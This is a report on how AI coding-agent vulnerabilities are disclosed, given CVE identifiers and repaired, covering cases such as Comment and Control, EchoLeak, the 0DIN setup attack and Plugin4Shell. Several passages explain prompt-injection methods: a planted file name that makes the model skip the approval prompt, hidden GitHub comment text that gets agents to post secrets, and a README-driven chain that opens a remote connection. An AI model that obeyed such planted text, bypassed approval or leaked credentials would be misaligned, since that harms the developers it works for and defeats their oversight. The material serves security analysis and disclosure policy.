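| CVE-2026-35021 | The path of a file that the user opens in an external editor | None reported | Normal use of Claude Code cannot trigger this code |
| CVE-2026-35022 | A setting that names a program for fetching credentials | The behaviour is "working as designed" | The program's help text documents the behaviour and warns about it |

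Anthropic had no right of first refusal over these identifiers, because it became a CNA only in late July. According to Arawa's *CVE-2026-35022*, VulnCheck reserved that identifier at 20:40 UTC on 31 March. Phoenix reported the flaw to Anthropic at 21:13. A CNA may reserve identifiers before it has settled the details, so this does not prove that VulnCheck had already reached a decision, but the process had started before Anthropic could respond. Today Anthropic would usually decide first whether such a flaw in Claude Code should get an identifier.

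The change history in *CVE-2026-35021* (2026), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, shows that VulnCheck added a "disputed" tag on 13 April but kept the description, severity scores and list of affected versions. The later rejection removed all of these, and the official record now contains only the reason for its withdrawal. Some copies are out of date, and OSV's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), last modified in July, still lists a critical flaw with a score of 9.3.

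VulnCheck rejected CVE-2026-35021 because normal usage cannot reach the code, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-35021* (2026). This reason is factual and unrelated to trust. Phoenix's evidence is consistent with it. Phoenix copied the pattern into a separate test program and showed that the shell would run a command hidden in a file name. This confirmed the coding mistake but did not show that an attacker could reach it in the product.

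It is debatable whether CVE-2026-35020 crosses a security boundary. Anthropic told Phoenix that "no security boundary is crossed" when someone who controls a program's environment makes it run a command. Tenable's *CVE-2026-35020* (2026) shows that VulnCheck eventually agreed. Phoenix replied that an attacker can set environment variables without running any code, by contributing a plain text file to a project or editing the configuration of a container or build service.

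Phoenix is right that writing a text file is different from running a program. But most of the routes on its list let an attacker set any variable, and some ordinary variables decide which programs run. The best known, PATH, tells the shell where to look for commands. Such an attacker could compromise the developer through many programs besides Claude Code, so fixing Claude Code would make little difference. Phoenix's case would have been stronger with a route that exposed only the terminal variable.

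The third record is the most consequential. Claude Code can get its login credentials by running a helper program named in its settings, and a project can supply those settings. The trust dialog protects the user from a hostile project in a normal session, but it doesn't appear in non-interactive mode, which build services use. Anthropic explained that whoever automates Claude Code "is asserting they have vetted the workspace". According to cvelogic's *CVE-2026-35022* (2026), VulnCheck's reason for the rejection was that the help text says to use this mode only in trusted directories.

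Phoenix objects that a build service fetches whatever a contributor proposes and runs the tools on it without vetting it, so an outsider could steal the service's credentials by changing the settings file in a proposed change. Phoenix tested only part of this. It passed the hostile value to Claude Code on the command line, and someone who can do that can already run commands. The test shows that the shell runs the value, but the claim that an outsider could supply it rests on Anthropic's explanation of how the mode works.

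A warning in the help text counts as documentation, but the CVE rule on defaults also requires the behaviour to be widely known among users. When Meged tested the vendors' own repositories, he found agents running on strangers' contributions. Phoenix also pointed out that Claude Code gives operators no way to switch off the helpers or confirm that the settings are unchanged since the last review. An operator who has read the warning must either avoid the mode for outside contributions or build the protection separately.

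Both sides appealed to Git, which also runs a helper program named in its settings to fetch passwords. Anthropic used the comparison to argue that the design is normal. In response, Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability* cites seven CVEs in Git's credential helpers and related tools since 2020. These flaws involve malformed web addresses and stray characters that could send a password to the wrong place. None involves an attacker replacing the helper, so they don't show that running a configured helper is a vulnerability. Anthropic's comparison is also incomplete, because downloading a project with Git does not normally bring the other person's Git settings with it, whereas a Claude Code settings file arrives with the rest of the project.

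Google reached the opposite conclusion about a similar design when it changed how Gemini CLI trusts folders in headless mode. The cases are not identical, because Gemini CLI also had a mistake in how it started its sandbox. When no person is present to approve a folder, Gemini CLI now requires the operator to have trusted it explicitly, while Claude Code treats the decision to run it there as approval.

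### Reports that vendors left out of scope

The Takedown study shows how common this disagreement is. Lee and colleagues examined eight agents by intercepting the messages between each agent and its model and studying the code. With default settings and no user approval, they used web pages or other outside content to run arbitrary commands through five agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine through four. They withheld the products' names because disclosure was still in progress.

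Lee and colleagues' results table lists 15 issues. Two led to a fix and a CVE, three are marked as duplicates of other people's reports (the text mentions only two), and the remaining ten are marked "Reported", with no outcome. Lee and colleagues say they left out issues that vendors considered intended behaviour and would not fix. Because the text also gives 15 as the total number of issues reported, it is unclear how many the vendors refused to fix.

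The two issues with CVEs were both errors in how an agent parsed commands, one involving line breaks and the other a character that inserts one command's output into another. In both cases, the vendor had written a rule about which commands could run, and the agent failed to apply it. No other kind of issue on the list has a CVE of its own. For example, one agent read and wrote files outside the project and fetched web pages, all without asking, but the vendor had no rule against this. The pattern is suggestive at most, because the numbers are small and three other parsing errors had no outcome yet.

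According to Lee and colleagues, vendors refused largely because the user starts the attack, for instance by asking the agent to read a web page that contains planted text. Lee and colleagues reply that searching the web and downloading projects are ordinary developer tasks, and that the consequences are severe. Taken literally, the vendors' argument would exclude almost every indirect prompt injection, since an agent usually reads outside content because a user has given it a task. Vendors also apply it inconsistently. Microsoft and Cursor both issued CVEs in 2025 for attacks that began with a developer asking an agent for help.

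In one agent that Lee and colleagues tested, the model sets a field in each tool call that determines whether the user sees an approval prompt. They planted a file name that told the model to mark the call as not requiring approval, and the agent then ran their command without asking the user. The vendor could describe this as the intended design working imperfectly. The CVE rules excuse imperfect defences but not fundamentally ineffective ones, and this one fails whenever the attacker controls the model, which is the situation it exists to handle.

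### A project with nothing malicious in it

GhostApproval has an obvious repair because the prompt named the wrong file. In June 2026 researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network (0DIN) demonstrated an attack in which every prompt could be accurate. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* describes how it unfolds against an agent such as Claude Code:

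1. The developer downloads a project whose README has normal-looking setup instructions, and the agent follows them.
2. A Python package fails on first use, as its author intended, and its error message recommends an initialisation command.
3. The agent runs that command, as a developer would, to recover from the error.
4. The command starts a script that fetches further commands from an internet record under the attacker's control and runs them, which gives the attacker a live connection to the machine with the developer's privileges.

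The hostile commands never appear in the project. A reviewer, a code scanner or the agent could read every file and find only a script that downloads something, as many legitimate installers do. In the Friendly Fire demonstration, by contrast, the hostile program was in the project, where a model could notice it.

Each premise of the trusted-folder argument is much stronger here. The user trusted the folder and asked for the project to be set up. Any approval prompt for the initialisation command would name the command that actually ran. The planted text is hard to call an injection, because its instructions matched the user's request. A developer working without an agent could have typed the same command and suffered the same attack, so the agent mainly removes a chance for someone to hesitate.

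0DIN recommends that agents show what a command will execute at runtime, as well as its text. That would help when a command calls a script inside the project, since the harness could display the script. It works less well for text that arrives over the network, because the attacker could change the record after the user has seen it. The harness would have to fetch the text, show it and then run that same copy. A script can also run in several stages, each of which downloads the next. 0DIN also recommends that developers treat setup instructions in unfamiliar projects as untrusted code, whatever their AI tool suggests. This is sound advice, but it doesn't change the agent.

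A CVE record for this attack is difficult to write. The package is the obviously hostile part, but its author built it to attack people, so it is ordinary malware and does not qualify. A record for the model would face NVIDIA's objection that users could not act on it.

The coding agent could get a CVE record only under some settings. If the user approved an accurate prompt, the agent did what the user allowed. If a classifier approved the command, as in Claude Code's auto mode, the attacker got past an inherently imperfect defence, which should not count as a vulnerability. But if an agent by default runs a project's commands with full network access and the developer's privileges, without a prompt or a sandbox, a CNA could call that an insecure default, particularly if the vendor had barely documented it. The record would then describe the default setting, with 0DIN's attack as only one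 example of what it allows.

A CNA that was still unsure could assign an identifier, but it would have to decide which products to list, and most agents that can install packages would qualify.

A vendor could make the case clearer by running all project commands in a sandbox by default and naming the sandbox as a security boundary. 0DIN's script could still start, but it could not connect to an address outside the permitted list or read the developer's credentials. Any flaw that let a script escape the sandbox would be an ordinary vulnerability, which the vendor could fix in a numbered release. However, many legitimate projects also download code the first time they run, so a sandbox strict enough to stop 0DIN's script would interrupt their setup too, and developers would have to decide which addresses to allow.

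## Repairs without a public notice, and notices that do not reach users

A vendor's fix for a reported flaw protects only the users who run the fixed version. If the product doesn't update itself, somebody also has to tell users why they need the new version. People often use "patched" to mean all of this, which does little harm for a desktop program that updates itself. But many agents run in automated workflows or on a company's own servers, where a vendor can fix a flaw that its users still have, or publish a notice that the people at risk never see.

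### Comment and Control

On 15 April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published Comment and Control, an attack that worked on three agents running in GitHub Actions. He first found the flaw in Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks proposed changes to a project for vulnerabilities. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University then helped him confirm it in Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent.

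All three agents read text that strangers can write on GitHub, such as the title of a proposed change or a comment on a bug report. They also had access to secrets, including keys for the vendors' models and tokens for the project repository. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes how planted text could make each agent collect these secrets and post them on GitHub, so the attacker needed no server. The Anthropic and Google workflows started automatically when a stranger posted the text. Copilot Agent started only after a project member assigned it the bug report, but the hostile instructions were in a part of the report that GitHub does not display.

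Anthropic's tool inserted the title into the prompt unchanged, started the agent without restricting its tools, and passed it every environment variable in the workflow. GitHub had more protections for Copilot. It removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell, scanned outgoing changes for keys, and put the agent behind a firewall. However, it did not remove secrets from the environments of other programs running alongside the shell, the scanner recognised keys only in their usual form, and the firewall had to allow traffic to GitHub, where the attacker could read the leaked secrets.

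Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic asked whether the technique could also steal GitHub tokens. It could, and in November the company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid a $100 bounty.

GitHub first closed the report as informative, saying that the issue was known and that it could not reproduce the attack. Guan replied with code he had extracted from Copilot, including the filter that removes secrets, to show that GitHub had designed the product to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him in March 2026. Such a filter is good evidence of an implicit security policy, regardless of what the vendor has put in writing.

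| Agent | Bounty | Change to the product | Vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | The tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection" |
| Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added "guardrail prompts" to the model's standing instructions | Accepted the report |
| Copilot Agent | $500 | None reported; GitHub was exploring further restrictions | A known architectural limitation |

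After these changes, the agents still read strangers' text while having access to secrets. Guan said in SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that Google's new prompts did not change the tools available to the agent. He also said that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different planted text. He had not attempted a full bypass after Anthropic's change, but his prediction is plausible. Anthropic had blocked "ps", a command that lists running programs, and Guan points out that another command can reveal the same data.

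He recommends allowing only the tools, secrets and network access that a job needs. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub published a security roadmap for Actions in March, with plans to limit the scope of secrets and add a firewall for outgoing connections. Both would work regardless of what the model did.

### Why the flaws had no identifiers

None of the three companies assigned a CVE identifier or published an advisory, according to The Next Web, and none appears to have done so since. Two later records, CVE-2026-12537 for Gemini CLI and CVE-2026-54316 for Claude Code, cover different flaws.

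The Next Web blames the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. It describes prompt injection as emergent model behaviour that vendors can only partly remedy. This is true of the model, but the CVE records that Microsoft and Cursor published in 2025 covered faults in the software around it. Comment and Control also involved such faults, because Anthropic's code determined which tools the agent could use and GitHub's code determined which programs the filter covered.

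The vendors' descriptions of the problem probably explain more. Anthropic said it had never meant the tool to resist prompt injection, GitHub described a limitation of its design, and Google changed only text that the model reads. By those descriptions, there was no defective version to list or repaired version to recommend. Google published a CVE record and a fixed version for Gemini CLI's later flaw, which did not depend on the model.

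Anthropic's account is hard to reconcile with its own severity rating. A company that scores a flaw at 9.4 out of 10 has in effect concluded that its product has a vulnerability, and the CVE rules advise CNAs to accept that conclusion. The vendors also didn't fully control whether a record was created. After April, Guan or anyone else could have requested an identifier through the CVE Program's other routes.

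Still, a CVE record for Anthropic's tool might have misled people. If it had listed the version that blocks "ps" as fixed, scanners would have treated every updated workflow as safe, although an attacker might have succeeded with a different command. A written advisory could have avoided this by telling maintainers which workflows were exposed, which tools to switch off and which keys to replace. Anthropic instead added a section on security considerations to its documentation, which existing users have little reason to reread unless someone tells them it has changed.

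### Workflows that stay on an old version

A GitHub Actions workflow is a file that lists the steps to run. When a step uses someone else's Action, such as Claude Code Security Review, the file also specifies which version to fetch. The version can be a moving label, such as the name of the main development branch, in which case GitHub fetches whatever the vendor most recently published there. Developers can instead "pin" the Action to one exact commit, a saved state of the code, so that the workflow runs the same code until someone edits the file.

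A repair without a notice reaches users who follow a moving label the next time their workflow runs, but it doesn't reach users who have pinned the Action. Many security teams recommend pinning because it protects a project if an attacker takes over the Action's repository and publishes hostile code. The users who miss an unannounced repair are therefore often following good advice. Tools that warn about old dependencies rely on advisories and CVE records. In this case there were none, so the tools could not warn these users.

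A project that pinned Claude Code Security Review before Anthropic's change would therefore still run the old code, including the command that Anthropic now blocks. From November 2025 to April 2026, its maintainers could have learned of the danger only from the new section in the documentation or the change in the code. Guan's post, rather than a notice from Anthropic, was the first general warning.

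Not every such project is at risk. By default, GitHub does not give secrets to workflows triggered by a proposed change from a fork (a copy of the project under another account). Strangers usually propose changes from forks, so the attack on Anthropic's tool needed a project that had relaxed this default. ThreatCluster notes that such projects exist. The attack on Google's agent used a bug report and comments, which the default for forks does not cover.

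GitHub runs Copilot Agent as a service, so users have no version to pin and any repair reaches them all at once. They may still need a notice, because a repair does not recover a stolen token. Guan advises projects to check whether any bug report they previously assigned to Copilot contained hidden text, but only people who have heard of the attack will do that. Users of Anthropic's tool also need to check past workflow logs and public comments, because the agent's output, including any secrets, appeared in both. According to Guan, few people read the logs.

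### EchoLeak

Microsoft, by contrast, published a CVE in 2025 for a comparable flaw that it repaired on its own servers, although customers had nothing to install. The flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant could later leak the recipient's data when it used that email to answer a question.

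The identifier was no use to a scanner, but it was useful in other ways. The record confirmed that Microsoft regarded the leak as a vulnerability, so customers did not have to rely on the researchers' word. It also gave the flaw a common name, which helped makers of similar assistants check their own products. Customers could also learn from it that their data might have been exposed before the repair, which a bank or hospital might have to investigate even after the flaw is fixed.

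The last of these reasons applies equally to Copilot Agent. Microsoft published an identifier for EchoLeak, but its subsidiary GitHub published none for the leak in Copilot Agent, which is also a hosted assistant. This may be because Microsoft could announce that it had fixed EchoLeak, while GitHub was still looking for ways to restrict Copilot's access to secrets. But the CVE rules do not require a fix, and customers need a warning more while a flaw remains open.

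OpenAI's policy of generally not assigning CVE identifiers to flaws on its own servers would leave out cases like EchoLeak. The policy makes sense if the only purpose of a record is to get people to update their software. It makes less sense when data has been stolen, because customers may have to replace keys or inform other people after the vendor has fixed the flaw.

### Records without the details that scanners need

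A published CVE record can also fail to reach the people it should warn. Security teams usually rely on scanners, and many scanners have drawn on the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST maintains. NIST's analysts added details to each CVE record, such as a severity score and a list of affected products, a step they call enrichment. On 15 April 2026, the day Guan published his attack, NIST (2026) announced that it would no longer try to enrich every record.

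NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software used within the federal government, and flaws in "critical software" as an executive order defines it (The Hacker News, 2026). Other records still appear in the database, labelled as lowest priority. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. Users can ask by email for a particular record, and NIST will schedule it as resources allow.

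The announcement does not list products, so it is unclear how many coding agents qualify. An agent that federal agencies use should qualify, but a record for a small open-source agent may have to wait until someone exploits the flaw. Until then, scanners that depend on the NVD have only the information that the CNA supplied. That information can be wrong. For example, the catalogue description of the Codex configuration flaw seems to include the fixed version among the vulnerable ones. NIST's analysts could make mistakes too, but they gave each record a second reading.

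NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the CNA has already provided one. Microsoft and Cursor's CNA scored two very similar attacks differently, one as local and one as a network attack. NIST's own scores let users compare such cases. Users can still request a NIST score, but they would first have to suspect a problem. The change matters more for desktop programs such as Cursor than for libraries such as LangChain, because scanners for open-source packages can use other databases, including OSV.

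NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. But submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same months of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying that the team's ability to keep up "is just not there".

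### More reports than people can check

At the forum that the CVE Program held on 30 July 2026, participants from other parts of the system described the same pressure. Some said reports had risen tenfold or more, and others described backlogs in publishing records and delays in issuing identifiers. They said AI tools had made it much easier to find flaws, but not equally easy to check findings or repair flaws. The participants chose to attend, and the organisers treated the polling as a trial, so these accounts show where the strain is but don't measure it precisely.

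The organisations' own numbers are more reliable. GitHub, whose CNA serves many open-source projects, had published more than 7,000 identifiers by early August, which its representative Madison Ficorilli believed was already a record for any CNA in one year. CISA was handling between 360 and 400 cases at a time. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Ficorilli said at DEF CON that many AI-generated reports in the first four months of 2026 were inaccurate. Later reports were mostly valid, but the false ones had become so convincing that a maintainer might find it easier to make the suggested change than to disprove the report. A code change made without a public notice is therefore not always evidence of a real vulnerability.

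Two speakers at the forum, Jerry Gamblin and Ben Edwards of the security company Empirical Security, warned against treating the volume of CVE records as a disaster. Gamblin argued that the CVE system exists to name flaws, that more organisations now report them, and that only a small fraction need urgent action. Edwards found signs of recent growth in how much individual CNAs published. He pointed out that a flaw found by AI becomes a CVE record only after people have reviewed it. This review slows the catalogue's growth, but it can also leave users unaware of a real flaw that is waiting in a queue.

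Gamblin is right that a longer catalogue does not mean a proportionate increase in danger, but it does make each notice easier to overlook. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led vulnerability coordination at CISA, told a conference in August that security leaders should be ready to explain why never patching a particular flaw is an option. Anthropic has since hired her as its head of vulnerability disclosure. Her advice is sensible for an organisation with thousands of open alerts, but it requires a good way of choosing which flaws to leave unpatched. A team that sorts by severity score would probably postpone Claude Code's API key leak, which scored only 5.3.

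Even a team that wants to act may not know that it has the affected product. At the forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers make it difficult to connect a flawed component to the products that contain it. She suggested that vendors include standard package addresses in the ingredient lists that accompany their software, so that a program can look up each component directly. This would help a company discover that an agent it uses contains a flawed version of LangChain, but it would not help with an Action pinned in a workflow file unless somebody had listed that too.

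### What attackers have exploited

CISA maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, a list of flaws for which it has evidence of real attacks. Langflow, an open-source tool for building agent workflows, has been on it repeatedly. It is not a coding agent, but organisations run it on their own servers, where it may hold keys for models and other services. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw Added to CISA KEV List Amid Ongoing Exploitation Evidence* covers the earliest of these listings, for CVE-2025-3248, in May 2025. Three more followed in 2026:

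| Identifier | What an attacker could do | Affected versions | Added to CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-33017 | Run code without logging in | Before 1.9.0 | Late March 2026 |
| CVE-2025-34291 | Take over an account, then run code | Up to 1.6.9 | 21 May 2026 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | Run code without logging in | 1.0.0 to 1.10.0 | By 6 August 2026 |

The March flaw in Langflow has the clearest timeline. According to Particle.news' *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow RCE to KEV, Sets April 8 Deadline*, the security companies Endor Labs and Sysdig saw attacks about 20 hours after Langflow published its advisory, although nobody had published a working exploit. The attackers then stole files containing keys. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*, explains that a public part of the server accepted Python code from anyone and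 ran it without a sandbox. CISA gave federal civilian agencies until 8 April to fix the flaw.

For such a flaw, the official signals come too late to prevent the first attacks. CISA adds a flaw to its list only after somebody has exploited it, and if the product meets neither of NIST's other criteria, only that listing moves the record up the queue at the NVD. An operator who had followed Langflow's own advisories would have had 20 hours before the first attacks, while one who waited for a scanner alert might have had no warning.

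The May listing suggests that some operators update very slowly. According to VPN Central's *CISA adds exploited Langflow origin validation flaw to KEV catalog* (2026), CVE-2025-34291 affects only versions up to 1.6.9, and the March listing had already given every operator a reason to move to 1.9.0. Some of the attacks behind the May listing may have happened before March, so the listing does not prove that servers were still running 1.6.9 in May. Operators who installed 1.9.0 soon had to update again, because the flaw listed in August affects versions up to 1.10.0, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026).

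Claude Code users are in a better position, because Anthropic delivers repairs through automatic updates and has forced people off dangerous versions. Anthropic's API key flaw needed no action from users whose copies had updated automatically. Langflow and OpenClaw depend on whoever runs each copy to install repairs, much as a pinned workflow depends on whoever maintains the file. A published notice can therefore be the only protection for users who must update manually, even when it is almost redundant for those who get automatic updates.

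The speed of the Langflow attacks is also the best argument for a quiet repair, because the advisory showed attackers where to look. A vendor whose product updates itself can reduce this risk by publishing the details after most users have the new version. Waiting helps much less with a pinned workflow or a self-hosted server, because users who have not heard of the flaw have no particular reason to update. Attackers can also sometimes see a quiet repair. Anthropic's change to Claude Code Security Review was visible in the tool's public code, so an attacker who follows such changes could have found it before most users knew of the flaw.

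There is much less evidence of real attacks on coding agents. Microsoft knew of no exploitation when it disclosed the flaw in Copilot's settings file, and The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval. The Next Web writes that attackers are already exploiting vulnerabilities in AI agents, but gives no example involving the three products in Guan's research.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none. The Langflow flaws were ordinary faults in a web server, and security companies routinely watch for attacks on web servers. Planted text that makes an agent publish a key leaves little for them to detect, because the agent, the workflow and GitHub all appear to be working normally. CISA's list also accepts only flaws that have a CVE identifier. Comment and Control had none, so CISA could not have listed it even if someone had used it to steal from a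 real project.

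## Whether public disclosure speeds repair

A researcher who reports a flaw privately usually also names a date for publishing it. The date gives the vendor a reason to act, and publication lets users protect themselves if the vendor has done nothing. Four measures help to judge whether this works better for some flaws than for others:

1. Whether a fix ships, meaning that the vendor releases a version that stops the reported attack.
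2. How long the fix takes, in days from the private report to the release.
3. Whether the flaw returns, because the first fix was incomplete or a later change undid it.
4. Whether users learn about it from an advisory, a CVE record or at least a release note that mentions the problem.

After the report on Comment and Control, Anthropic changed its review tool, but the agent could still reach the secrets, and users received no advisory.

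### The economics of a deadline

A vendor pays for a patch, while its users suffer most of the damage if attackers arrive first. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) built a model on this difference in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In simplified form, suppose the vendor releases its patch on day τ and the flaw becomes public on day T. Let C(τ) be the cost of having a patch ready by day τ, which is higher for an earlier day, and let L(τ, T) be the users' losses from attacks. The best release date for everyone together minimises

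C(τ) + L(τ, T),

but the vendor minimises

C(τ) + λL(τ, T),

where λ is the share of users' losses that comes back to the vendor through lost sales, support costs and damage to its reputation. Because λ is usually less than 1, the vendor tends to wait too long. An earlier T means that more attackers know of the flaw on each day without a patch, so delay costs the vendor more and it releases sooner. The model also addresses the worry that a short deadline produces a careless patch. Arora and colleagues found that giving the vendor more time does not always improve the patch's quality.

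The main objection to publishing a flaw without a fix is that it hurts the people it is meant to help. How much it hurts them depends on whether attackers already know about the flaw. A case from ordinary software in October 2026 involved PHP, the programming language behind many websites, which had two critical flaws that let an outsider run commands on a server. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, a researcher found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz independently found both. PHP's maintainers and several companies prepared the fixes in private for about two months. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that details then leaked and the maintainers scheduled emergency releases.

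Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* dates the fix to 21 October. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days earlier, so at least one attacker had the details before the public did, and the embargo had already stopped protecting users. Disclosure still led to more attacks, with widespread attempts to exploit the flaws, and CISA added both to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October.

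AI makes both effects stronger. When several teams can find the same flaw with similar models, a vendor has less reason to assume that a privately reported flaw is still secret. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt the PHP exploit to a new target in hours, although the open models it tested could not. A researcher who publishes before a fix exists now gives users less time to react.

### Evidence from ordinary software

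Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) ran the best-known statistical test in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC, an American centre that passes reports to vendors and publishes them later, with records from SecurityFocus, a public source of vulnerability reports. Some vendors were therefore working on a patch before the flaw was public and others afterwards. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment.

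If the daily chance of a patch is constant, the average wait is one divided by that chance, so a vendor that would have taken 50 days in private would take about 20 after disclosure. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source projects were faster than makers of closed software. The study did not randomly assign which flaws became public, and those that became public early may have been easier to find and fix. The analysis accounted for severity and type of vendor, and a second data set gave consistent results, but these checks could not remove this problem entirely.

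Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied a fixed deadline since 2014. A vendor generally has 90 days to release a fix before the team publishes the flaw, and can get 14 more if a fix is nearly ready. In *A walk through Project Zero metrics*, Ryan Schoen (2022) counted 376 flaws the team reported under this policy from 2019 to 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 (93.4%), declined to fix 14 and not yet fixed the other 11. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Only one flaw missed its deadline in 2021, although 14% needed the extra days.

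Project Zero's record has no comparison group, so it can't show how fast the same vendors would have been without a deadline. The vendors were improving their own processes over the same years, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from a stranger. Average repair times under the same deadline ranged from 25 days for Linux to 83 for Microsoft and 109 for Oracle. Still, almost every vendor delivered a fix, and most did so before publication.

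In July 2025 the team began a trial that addresses the fourth measure. The team announces the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. The trial's main aim is to alert companies that build on other people's software, because a fix in a component may take a long time to reach products that contain it.

### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents can install plugins, which are packages of extra tools and instructions, from catalogues called marketplaces. Plugin authors can change their code after a review, so a marketplace can pin a plugin to the identifier of a reviewed commit, much as a workflow file can pin an Action. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the pinned commit but never checked which code they received.

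The flaw arises because Git may interpret the pinned commit identifier as the name of something else in the plugin's repository. Whoever controls the repository can use this ambiguity to supply different code while the pin still looks intact. Gemini CLI had a related flaw at another step. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so a hostile version could arrive without any action by the user. The AI model plays no part in the error. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line repair that compares the installed commit with the pin and stops if they differ.

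AIR found the flaw in May and reported it to all four vendors in June. This is close to a natural experiment, a comparison that nobody designed, because the vendors had the same kind of flaw, were notified in the same month and had flaws that were equally easy to repair. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September, ten days after publication.

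| Agent | Response by 27 September | Days from report to fix | What the vendor told users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fix in 2.1.179, released 16 June | At most 15 | Nothing in the release notes |
| Codex | Fix in 0.146.0, released between 24 July and 5 August | 24 to 65 | One line in the changelog |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Still open after at least 89 | GitHub blocks the branch names the attack needs |
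| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, as Google confirmed on 4 August | None | Move to Antigravity, its newer agent |

The ranges are wide because AIR gives only the month of its reports. For Codex, Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.146.0-alpha.7* (2026) shows that version 0.146.0 was still in testing on 24 July, and *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (2026) dates version 0.146.1 to 5 August. AIR confirmed OpenAI's fix on 12 August.

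Anthropic and OpenAI released their fixes before publication, so publication did not cause them. The expected publication date may have hurried the two companies, or they may have responded as they usually do to a serious report. Microsoft and Google released no fix in the ten days after publication. AIR gave the vendors 79 to 108 days in total, about as long as Project Zero gives, and two of the four products had a fix by the end of that time. With only four cases, the gap between this 50% and Project Zero's 93% could easily be chance.

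The cost of the repair cannot explain the difference between the vendors. Google was retiring Gemini CLI and had moved ordinary users to Antigravity in June, so it had little commercial reason to maintain the older agent. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, could point to a partial protection. It refuses branch names that look like commit identifiers, so plugins hosted there are safe from the version of the attack that affects Copilot. But ilSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports the researchers' reply that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts. Sakis's *Plugin4Shell* (2026) reports that AIR had heard nothing from Microsoft about Copilot itself since June.

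Digital Matters reports that GitHub's documentation describes a pinned installation as immune to later changes in a plugin's branches. The CVE glossary treats the violation of an explicit policy like this as a vulnerability. GitHub was also extending the feature, since *github/copilot-cli v1.0.70-0* lists pinning to an exact commit as an addition to Copilot's command-line tool. Yet Digital Matters found no CVE identifier for the flaw in any of the four agents, and no vendor advisory.

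Microsoft and Google have fixed similar flaws in other products. AISLE, another security company, found that a single click on a malicious link in a commit message could run commands in Cursor, VS Code and Antigravity, and all three products now have a fix. Google also fixed GhostApproval in Antigravity. Repair therefore seems to depend on the product as much as on the company, and a disclosure deadline puts little pressure on a vendor that has already decided to drop the product.

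On the third measure, none of these accounts reports a way around either fix, although the Codex fix was less than two months old when AIR published. On the fourth, OpenAI did slightly better than Anthropic, because its changelog includes "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", which a careful reader could recognise as a security fix. Sakis points out that the notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 cover things like scrolling, so a reader would not have known that the update mattered. The harm was probably small, because both agents update themselves unless the user has turned that off.

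AIR also sells protection for plugins and says its customers were unaffected. Its claim to have found the first supply-chain vulnerability in the AI agent ecosystem is doubtful, because OX had planted a test entry in public directories of MCP servers by April. The Codex changelog still supports AIR's account of the flaw.

### Rehberger's month of daily disclosures

Plugin4Shell covers one flaw. Johann Rehberger tested vendors more broadly in August 2025 with the Month of AI Bugs, a series of roughly one post a day on his blog, Embrace The Red. Most posts described how planted text could make a coding agent run commands or leak data. He had already reported the flaws privately, in several cases months earlier.

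Six of the coding agents in the series had a fix for the main reported flaws by the day of the relevant post: Cursor, Amp, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro. Five did not: Devin, OpenHands, Google's Jules, Windsurf and Cline. Codex is hard to classify because the attack depended on the network access the user had allowed. Cognition, which makes Devin, had known of Rehberger's findings for more than 120 days, and Windsurf's makers had known for nearly three months.

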